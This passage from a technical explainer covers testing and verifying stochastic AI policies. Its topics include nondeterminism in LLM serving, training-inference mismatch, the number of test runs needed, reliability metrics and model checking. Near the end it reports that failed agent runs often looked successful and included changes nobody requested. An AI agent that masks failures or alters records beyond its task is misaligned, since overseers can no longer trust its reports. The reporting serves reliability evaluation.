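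Such a difference passes through the rest of the network and slightly changes the scores. This usually has no visible effect, but it can swap two tokens that are almost tied for the top score. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs hardly matched after the first difference.

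The final answers can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For each user, other people's requests act like a hidden part of the state. A vehicle that runs its own network on one reading at a time avoids this problem because its batch size is always one, but a fleet that sends its readings to a shared server does not.

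Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. On a shared server, one user's need for repeatability can also slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues found that making one of eleven requests deterministic cut the server's output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

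Researchers reduced this cost considerably during 2026:

- Gond and colleagues generate tokens with the fast kernels, recheck them in blocks of a fixed size and discard everything after the first mismatch. In the test with eleven requests, this raised the output to 911 tokens per second.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill up every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels, although it wastes a lot of computation when few requests are active.
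- Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fix in advance the choices that used to depend on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose developers use batch-invariant kernels throughout training and service, with what they call minimal overhead.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may not guarantee identical scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They varied the batch, how the server divided up a prompt, and its reuse of stored results. On one Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every type of test. Qin and colleagues built their own server, proved mathematically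 that it gives identical scores under these variations, and confirmed this in 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also point out that a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Rounding also affects which policy training produces. Nagarajan and colleagues trained five networks on the video game Breakout with the same starting parameters and random seeds. With deterministic processor operations, all five were identical. When the researchers let the processor add numbers in varying order and changed nothing else, the standard deviation of the final scores was 12.4% of their mean. Tiny rounding differences eventually led to different actions, which led to different training data.

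Reinforcement learning for language models has an additional weakness because it usually relies on two programs. The sampler generates answers quickly, and the trainer recalculates the probability of each token and updates the parameters. Both load the same parameters but round differently. When Xin and colleagues compared them, the probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. The actions therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, which violates an assumption of basic policy-gradient methods.

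When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ignored this mismatch in a test on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training. At about the same time, the KL divergence between sampler and trainer, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, spiked. When the numerics matched exactly, the divergence stayed at zero and training ran smoothly. Xin and colleagues also saw a standard run collapse and a matched run remain stable.

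Training also ran smoothly when Thinking Machines Lab corrected for the mismatch by weighting each token by p/q, where p is the trainer's probability for it and q the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this correction can itself become unstable. They write the weight as

p/q = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

where ε measures the disagreement between the two programs, separately from how probable the token is. If exp(ε) is 2, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.01, but a token with p = 0.1 gets 1.9. Very large disagreements are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can switch a token to a different subnetwork. A few tokens with enormous weights can then dominate an update. Yu and colleagues cap the weights,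 with a tighter cap for more probable tokens, and got the best average results among the methods they compared on three such models.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes it to the number format and reports that using a format with more digits of precision practically eliminates it. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the two programs may round at different points in the calculation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch arises from unstable training, and reports that making smaller updates when answers suddenly get longer suppresses it. These findings are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and unstable training amplifies it. The runs with exactly matching numerics show that removing the rounding differences can be enough, but not that it is the only remedy.

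The trainer's probabilities describe a slightly different policy from the one in service, so tests should use the same program and settings that will serve users.

### Lower temperatures, cut-offs and recorded seeds

Engineers can also keep the random draw but restrict it, either by lowering the temperature or by cutting off improbable actions. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable actions, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable actions whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then scale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. The table shows how these settings change the probability that the vehicle continues into the ordinary pallet and into the one with transparent crates.

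| Setting | Ordinary pallet | Transparent crates |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.49% | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.004% | 46% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0 | 53% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 0 | 40% |
| Most probable action only | 0 | 100% |

Every restriction helps with the ordinary pallet, where "continue" has the lowest score. With transparent crates, "continue" has the highest score, so lowering the temperature makes the policy choose it more often. Top-k removes the safe action of steering. Top-p removes nothing, because all three actions are needed to reach a total probability of 95%. Relying on these methods for safety assumes that dangerous actions have low probabilities, which is reasonable only to the extent that training has taught the policy to recognize the danger.

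Unlike a lower temperature, cut-offs have the advantage of reducing some probabilities to exactly zero. This advantage is limited for language models, because an agent can delete the wrong folder with a command made up entirely of probable tokens. Cut-offs can also interfere with learning. If the sampler discards rare tokens but the trainer calculates probabilities as if it had not, the two are again using different policies.

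Recording random seeds helps people investigate an accident but does not change its probability. Software calculates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, using a fixed procedure, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the draw. On a shared server, the seed must be tied to the individual request. Zhao and colleagues explain that a request may move to a different place in the batch during processing and must still receive the same random numbers. SGLang's sampler achieves this by using a fixed formula to calculate the noise for each choice from the seed.

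A seed is of little use if the scores change. Suppose the vehicle brakes for any random number up to 0.7275 and steers for those just above. A draw of 0.7274 makes it brake, but if a rounding difference lowers the boundary to 0.7273, the same draw makes it steer. Exact replay therefore needs both a fixed seed and deterministic numerics. Xin and colleagues combined the two and could replay whole rollouts exactly, even when the server was handling different requests at the same time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists what else has to stay the same, including the processor model, the software versions, the number format and the way the model is divided among processors. An operator who replaces the hardware after an incident may be unable to reproduce the incident.

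Seeding the policy also does not reproduce the randomness in its environment, and a physical environment such as a warehouse floor cannot be seeded. Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness in their training program its own seeded generator, including one for the game itself. When they let the game's randomness vary between runs, the agents soon reached different situations, and sharing the other seeds helped little. A collision can be replayed only if the vehicle has logged the exact inputs to the network at every step, including any memory, along with the parameter version, the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator.

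## How many test runs does a stochastic policy need?

Test suites commonly run each scenario, or fixed starting situation, only once. This is enough for a deterministic policy in a repeatable simulator, because a second run would be identical, but a stochastic policy needs more runs. At temperature 1, the warehouse vehicle drives into the ordinary pallet once in 204 encounters on average, so it has a 99.5% chance of passing a single test and a 61% chance of passing 100 in a row.

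### Counting failure-free runs

If every run fails independently with the same probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below a limit p₀, a tester has to make n so large that a policy failing at the rate p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the division gives 29,955.8, so the tester needs 29,956 runs without a failure. When p₀ is small, the answer is close to 3/p₀, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p₀) is about −p₀.

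| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

By the same formula, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that tests on real robots often consist of 10 to 60 trials, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and 60 with one as high as 4.9%. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that accidents are rarer than one per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about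 300 million miles without one.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. At temperature 0.5, the vehicle hits the ordinary pallet about once in 25,000 encounters, two and a half times less often than a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. It would still have only a 30% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a collision. Allowing up to three collisions in 77,600 runs gives the same 95% confidence and raises the vehicle's chance of passing to 62%. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts.

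### More scenarios or more repeats?

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs could try 1,000 scenarios once each or 50 scenarios 20 times each. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give a formula for the variance of the average result that settles part of this choice. For D randomly chosen scenarios with m runs each, it is

Var = ( τ² + E[θ(1 − θ)] / m ) / D

where θ is the failure probability in a scenario and τ² is the variance of θ between scenarios. The product Dm is the total number of runs. If that total is fixed, extra repeats leave the second part of the variance unchanged and increase the first, because they leave room for fewer scenarios.

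If the vehicle fails 1% of the time in nine scenarios out of ten and 31% of the time in the tenth, its overall failure rate is 4%. With 1,000 scenarios run once each, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.6 percentage points. With 50 scenarios run 20 times each, it is 1.4 points, about the same as with 200 scenarios run once each.

Repeats are better for finding out which scenarios are dangerous. One of the bad scenarios passes a single run 69% of the time, but it passes 20 runs in a row only about once in 1,700 attempts. It is therefore sensible to run many scenarios once, then repeat those that failed, came close to failing or would do the most harm if they failed.

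Repeated runs also help when comparing two versions of a policy on the same scenarios. Hard scenarios are usually hard for both versions, so subtracting the results scenario by scenario removes much of the variation in difficulty. The remaining variation comes mostly from the randomness of each run, which repeats average out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two models, while a paired comparison with repeated answers can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

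The loss from 1,000 runs to 200 is an example of correlation between runs. If two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then n runs in groups of m carry about as much information on the overall rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. In the example, ρ is 0.21 and m is 20, so the divisor is 5. If the vehicle always failed in one scenario in 10,000 and never in the others, ρ would be 1 and repeats would be worthless, so the tester would need 29,956 different scenarios. If every scenario had the same failure probability, 29,956 repeats of a single scenario would do.

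Runs can be correlated for less obvious reasons. Tests on one afternoon share sunlight and dust on the lens, and successive encounters in one rollout share a battery level. A thousand runs with the same random seed are copies of one run. Software agents can leave behind files or database entries that change the next attempt, so Li and colleagues reset all records before each run.

### Deciding when to stop

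If a collision occurs in run 20,000 of 29,956, the tester may be tempted to start again and report only the series that succeeds. A policy exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one series, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers add trials after an unclear comparison of two policies. A test designed for a fixed number of trials no longer has its stated error rate if the tester extends it after seeing the results.

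Sequential tests allow the tester to check the results after every run. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running score of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The score starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score cannot grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it gets there and still have 95% confidence. With ξ = 0.5, this takes eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds. On data from robot trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. It gained some of this from scoring partial progress, which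 carries more information than success or failure alone.

The same idea works for a limit on one policy's failure rate. The tester can use the score to compare a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the limit of 1 in 10,000. Each clean run then multiplies the score by about 1.00009, and each failure divides it by 10. The score reaches 20 after about 33,300 clean runs if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 25,600 to the clean runs needed. With no failures, this test takes 11% more runs than the fixed one, but it can continue after a failure.

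### What an average return hides

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually report a policy's average return instead of its failure rate. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) uses an imaginary robot cook to show how an average can hide failures. One policy makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Another has the same expected return but makes a slightly worse breakfast every day.

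They propose measuring the spread of the returns R with the median absolute deviation:

MAD = median( |R − median(R)| )

Half of the runs lie closer to the median than this, and half lie further away. To rank policies, they use a lower confidence bound:

LCB = P − ασ

Here P is the average return, σ is the MAD, and α is how much average return the user would give up for a smaller spread. Despite its name, this number has no confidence level, because α reflects the user's preference.

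Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. For a chosen fraction α, it is

CVaR_α(R) = E[ R | R ≤ VaR_α(R) ]

where VaR_α(R) is the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the others. At α = 5%, CVaR is the average return of the worst 5% of runs.

These measures can give very different results for the safety of the same policy. For example, in 1,000 encounters at temperature 1, the vehicle might brake 727 times for a return of 5, steer 268 times for a return of 4 and collide 5 times for a return of 0. The average return is then 4.71. The median is 5, and most runs have that return, so the MAD is zero and the LCB is 4.71 however large α is. The worst 50 runs consist of the 5 collisions and 45 of the runs with steering, so the CVaR at 5% is 3.6. At 1% it is 2, and at 0.5% it is 0. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few extreme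 runs hardly affect it, which makes it a good measure of everyday consistency but a poor measure of rare accidents.

Their experiments do show how much returns can vary even when the policy does not sample its actions. They trained policies for two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, using ten random seeds per method, and ran 256 rollouts of each policy. One method, soft actor-critic, trains a stochastic policy, but they switched off its sampling for the tests. The remaining variation came from changes to the starting position and, in some tests, from noise they added to the actions, sensor readings, rewards or network parameters.

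| Robot and noise | Soft actor-critic: average return | Soft actor-critic: MAD | Reproducibility-trained: average return | Reproducibility-trained: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, starting position only | 7,269 | 1.70 | 5,156 | 0.11 |
| Ant, noisy actions | 6,752 | 119 | 4,790 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah, starting position only | 5,656 | 151 | 2,450 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy actions | 4,701 | 210 | 2,818 | 134 |

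The second method makes random changes to a network's parameters and repeatedly moves towards those that give a high average return and a small spread over 32 runs. Its policies were more consistent, but their average returns were much lower. For the Ant with noisy actions, the more consistent policy has the higher LCB once α exceeds about 17. When only the starting position varies, α has to exceed about 1,300, and few users would give up 1,300 points of return to reduce the spread by one point.

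A policy can also get the same return in every run while behaving differently. People find it harder to avoid a robot that takes a different path to the same goal each time. Flageat and colleagues therefore applied the MAD to behavior too, such as how long each of the robot's feet touched the ground.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposed seven measures of reliability. Five describe training, and two describe a finished policy: the interquartile range of its returns (the width of the middle half) and their CVaR. In tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) applied the CVaR measure to policies that defend simulated computer networks, using the 5% tail of 1,000 episodes per policy.

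Bates and colleagues also found that the usual reward can leave out harm entirely. If an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same time step, the reward doesn't reflect the compromise. They therefore counted the largest number of compromised machines at any point in the step. CVaR can't account for an accident that the return leaves out or that never occurs during testing. With 256 rollouts, the worst 5% are only 13 runs, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will probably not be among them.

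### Language-model agents that succeed only some of the time

Tests of language-model agents commonly use two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters when every failure affects someone, as when an agent handles customer refunds. For an agent that succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual estimate of pass^k as the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n.

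Li and colleagues tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
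| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks passed in every run was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. Its failures are also easier to plan around, because they are concentrated in tasks that it never completes. However, an agent that passes a task in 20 out of 20 runs could still have a 14% failure rate on that task. Some of the variation between runs came from the environment, because another language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time.

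Other tests in 2026 found similar gaps:

- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.
- In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3 with one set of tools, based on five attempts at each of 17 engineering problems.
- In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs of 50 tasks produced 24 that passed at least once, of which only 12 passed every time. Among tasks whose scores varied, those with a recorded pass tended to do worse when repeated, and those with a recorded failure tended to do better. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall average gave no sign of them.

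Lowering the temperature does not make agents consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero wherever the model supported it. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Consistency was low for all models and improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

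*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether a change has made an agent more reliable by comparing the number of successes on each task before and after the change. This can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which a count of the tasks the agent completes in every run would miss.

### Aiming tests at rare failures

In random testing, most runs cover situations the policy handles well. Importance sampling tests the dangerous situations more often than they occur in service and corrects for this by weighting the failures. If situation x occurs with probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the test, each failure in x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

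With top-p sampling at 0.95, the vehicle never hits an ordinary pallet but hits 40% of those with transparent crates. If one encounter in 1,000 involves such crates, the true collision rate is 0.0004, and an ordinary test of 1,000 runs has a 67% chance of finding no collision. A tester who uses transparent crates in half of the 1,000 runs should see about 200 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004. Its standard error is 0.000025, and ordinary testing would need about 625,000 runs to be as precise.

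The estimate is reliable only if the assumed frequencies are right. If transparent crates really appear in 3 encounters in 1,000, the true rate is three times the estimate. Importance sampling can also miss a danger that nobody thought to test more often. Each of the 500 runs with ordinary pallets has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected collision among them would raise the estimate from 0.0004 to 0.0024. If such a collision is possible but doesn't occur in the test, the estimate is too low and nothing in the results shows it.

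Testers often don't know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which failed more often. Their simulated humanoid robot had trained for about 300,000 episodes and fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. When the predictor chose the starting positions, finding a fall took 33 episodes on average for the median policy.

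They then used the same predictor for importance sampling. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. It is best to sample starting positions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the probability of starting from x and f(x) is the probability of failing from there. The formula uses a square root because the outcome is random even from a fixed start. A start that fails 1% of the time should therefore get a tenth as many runs as an equally common one that always fails, rather than a hundredth.

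Uesato and colleagues also had to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid's policy. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. The method depends on the final policy failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training has introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct the tests away from it.

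Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. Researchers first developed it to test software that prevents collisions between aircraft. A second learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors and other people's movements. Its reward is the sum of log p(xₜ), where p(xₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ, minus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore learns to cause failures with the most likely disturbances it can find. If the policy being tested is stochastic, its random choices of action can count as disturbances too.

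In the earlier glare example, the vehicle has a 10% chance of meeting glare and then a 4% chance of continuing into the pallet, so this route has a probability of 0.004. A route through two sensor failures, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a probability of at most one in a million, so the search would favor the glare route. Other routes can only add to the total, so the collision rate is at least 0.004 if the simulator's probabilities are right. The search doesn't give an upper limit, because it may have missed other routes.

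Search-based testing does not require probabilities. The tester describes a scenario by a few numbers, such as the pallet's position and the brightness of the light, and chooses a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between vehicle and pallet. An evolutionary algorithm runs a set of scenarios, keeps those with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and repeats. The algorithm can use the gap to guide its search long before any collision occurs, whereas pass-or-fail results would give it no guidance until then.

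A stochastic policy makes this search noisy, because the same scenario produces a different gap each time. If the algorithm tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and the vehicle hits the pallet in one of every 204 encounters on average regardless of scenario, about five scenarios will show a collision by luck. The tester should therefore rerun the worst scenarios with new seeds before concluding that they are unusually dangerous. A confirmed collision proves that the fault exists and gives engineers a case to fix, but it does not show how often the fault will occur in service, since the algorithm was looking for bad scenarios. A search that finds no collisions is weak evidence of safety, and how weak depends on how well the same search finds faults that engineers have planted.

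For a single known state, testers can often calculate the probability of a dangerous action from the network's output, without any test runs. Calculating it for whole rollouts is harder.

### Writing a pass criterion for a random output

For a policy that gives every action some probability, the criterion has to limit the rate of failures and specify how confident the tester must be that the limit is met. An absolute rule such as "the vehicle must not hit the pallet" is not usable. The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested succeeded on 60.8% of 500 missions, which appeared to meet its 60% target. With 95% confidence, however, that result shows only that the true success rate is above about 57%. Establishing the 60% with the same score would take about 10,000 missions.

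For the warehouse vehicle, a complete criterion could read:

*The validated version, at temperature 0.5, meets ordinary pallets in 77,600 simulated encounters, with start positions and lighting drawn independently from the warehouse's records. It passes if it touches the pallet in no more than 3 of them. A run that breaks off counts as a collision, and a changed version starts again from zero.*

This fixes the policy, its sampling settings, the range of situations, the unit counted and the stopping rule. It also prevents testers from discarding inconvenient runs as technical faults. Li and colleagues likewise count system errors as failures.

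An overall limit can hide a rare but terrible scenario, so the criterion should set separate limits for known dangers. For example, it could require 299 encounters with transparent crates and no collision, which would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%. The vehicle would fail this test at once. But separate limits increase the chance of a lucky pass. If a policy's failure rate is exactly at the limit in each of 100 scenarios, it will pass about five of the tests. To keep the chance of even one wrong pass below 5%, the tester needs 757 clean runs per scenario instead of 299.

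Testers need to define failure just as carefully, particularly for software agents. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that 67% looked successful from the outside, because the agent had changed some records, the last tool had reported no error, and the conversation had ended normally. Only comparing the database with the correct final state revealed the failure. In 43% of the failed attempts, that comparison also showed changes nobody had asked for.

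*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as a separate requirement, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. A criterion can also set separate limits, allowing, say, 5% of refunds to need correction by a person but no more than 1 in 10,000 to go to the wrong customer. Establishing the first limit at 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure, and establishing the second takes 29,956.

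## Can the failure probability be calculated instead of sampled?

A tester needs 29,956 test runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. If engineers know how the environment responds to each action, they can calculate the failure probability instead. The usual tool is a probabilistic model checker, a program that uses a model of a system to compute how likely the system is to meet a stated requirement.

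### Turning the policy into a Markov chain

The method of Gross and Spieker starts from a Markov decision process that describes the environment. Beginning at the initial state, their program queries the trained network for its action probabilities and adds every state that an action with a probability above zero can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The program then combines the policy's randomness with the environment's:

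P(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) × P(s′|s,a)

The result is a Markov chain, which contains no decisions, only probabilities of moving from one state to another. The 6% in Gross and Spieker's earlier four-position example is one of these probabilities. The probability of moving up is 0.3, and an upward move lands on a certain square with probability 0.2, which gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Otherwise the upward move leads to a different square, which adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the probability of going there.

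The same sum works for the warehouse vehicle. Suppose a wet floor makes braking fail once in 100 attempts, while steering still always works. At temperature 1, the probability of a collision at an ordinary pallet is 0.727 × 0.01 + 0.268 × 0 + 0.0049 × 1, or 1.2%. With sampling switched off, it is 1%.

Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains its main operators: "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". With these, an engineer can write in a few symbols that an office robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. Gross and Spieker use a version that adds probabilities, where P(◇ collision) is the probability of ever colliding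 and P(◇≤k collision) is the probability of colliding within k steps.

The bounded probability follows from a simple recursion. Let p_k(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a collision. Otherwise p_0(s) is 0, and

p_k(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s) × p_{k−1}(s′)

If the vehicle on the wet floor meets a pallet at every step, the failure probability is 1.2% for one step and 2.4% for two. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that Storm, the model checker Gross and Spieker use, computes such probabilities on the whole chain with only a small numerical error. With no sampling error, engineers can also measure small effects. For example, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes removing one input at a time from a treatment policy and recalculating the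 patients' survival probability to see how much each input matters.

### Three games, with and without sampling

Gross and Spieker compared two calculations for each trained policy. One followed only the most probable action in each state, and the other followed every action the policy might sample. The policies were trained for Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road; Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects; and Avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles.

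| Event | Top action only: probability | States | Time | All possible actions: probability | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses safely | 0.7 | 123 | 2.5 s | 0.7 | 496 | 11 s |
| Freeway: returns to its start | 1.0 | 21 | 0.5 s | 1.0 | 272 | 6 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 8,192 | 146 s | 1.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 625 | 1.5 s | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

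In Crazy Climber, the same network never collides if it always takes its top action, but is certain to collide eventually if it samples. A failure probability calculated without sampling would therefore be wrong for a policy deployed with sampling on. This mistake is easy to make because some tools model only one action per state. *COOL-MC* (2026), which checks a policy for managing a hospital's stock of blood platelets, builds its chain this way, so its results describe a policy that runs without sampling.

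However, the collision probability of 1.0 may overstate the danger, because the Crazy Climber question has no time limit. In a finite Markov chain, if a collision remains possible from every state the policy can reach, the probability of an eventual collision is 1, however small the chance at each step. A warehouse vehicle that hits one pallet in 204 and one that hits one in a million would both have an eventual collision probability of 1.0, but over 1,000 encounters their probabilities would be 99.3% and 0.1%. The trained climber evidently did not collide immediately, since it earned 1 point per level and averaged 76 points per episode over a window of 100 training episodes. Calculating the probability of a collision within a set number of steps would have shown how soon it collides.

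The two calculations agree to two decimal places on the Avoidance question, which is bounded, but this agreement covers only one number. The sampling policy reaches 25 times as many states, and some of these could matter for a requirement that nobody checked.

For Freeway, the calculated probability that the chicken crosses is 0.7, which also corrects a sampled figure of 0.78. The sampled figure is the average score over 100 training episodes, with 1 point per crossing. Chance could explain most of the gap, because the standard error for 100 such episodes is almost 5 percentage points. The policy was also still changing during training.

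Gross and Spieker also checked each game without any policy, which gives the highest probability that any policy could achieve. This maximum was 1.0 in all four games, and no check took more than 2 seconds. The sampling policy reached exactly as many states as this unrestricted check in every game, presumably because softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. The long times in the table come almost entirely from building the chain, which requires querying the network in every state.

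### One decision or a whole rollout?

This method needs a finite list of states, but a vehicle's distance from a pallet can take any value in a range. Software for verifying neural networks can cover such a range, though usually for a single decision, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. Engineers specify a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a margin of error around "pallet ahead", and the software determines whether any of them makes the network choose an unsafe action. This check needs no model of the environment.

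Some of these programs search for an input that breaks the rule, which gives engineers a concrete case to debug. Others calculate limits on the network's outputs over all the permitted inputs, and split them into smaller sets if the limits are too loose. The time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, exact methods took 6,352 seconds to map the whole region of inputs that lead to unsafe actions. A probabilistic approximation found 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

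For a policy that samples, the rule has to limit the probability of the unsafe action, not just its rank. Many verifiers are designed for piecewise-linear networks, and softmax is not piecewise linear. Engineers can instead check the gap between two scores before softmax is applied. At temperature 1, if the score for braking always exceeds the score for "continue" by at least 13.82, the probability of "continue" is below one in a million. If this holds in every state where the vehicle might meet a pallet, the chance of drawing "continue" even once in 1,000 draws is below 0.1%.

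A proof about single decisions cannot rule out small errors that compound over many steps. Multi-step verification can detect these errors because it follows the policy and its environment together over time. According to Marzari and colleagues, its main obstacle is scale, and it still lacks standard benchmarks.

### Grouping continuous states into regions

Model checking can be applied to continuous states by dividing them into a finite number of regions. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for policies that sample their actions. Because a policy's action probabilities vary within a region, they calculated a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action. The model checker then used the worst combination of probabilities within these limits at every step. They proved that the resulting failure probability is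 never below the true probability of failure within k steps, for any starting state in the region.

Suppose that across one region the vehicle's score for braking lies between 4.8 and 5.2, for steering between 3.9 and 4.1, and for continuing between −0.2 and 0.2. Combining the highest score for continuing with the lowest scores for the other two gives a 0.71% probability of continuing, and the opposite combination gives 0.34%. Over 20 encounters in this region, the collision probability is at most 13.3%. For a vehicle whose scores are always 5, 4 and 0, the actual collision probability is 9.4%.

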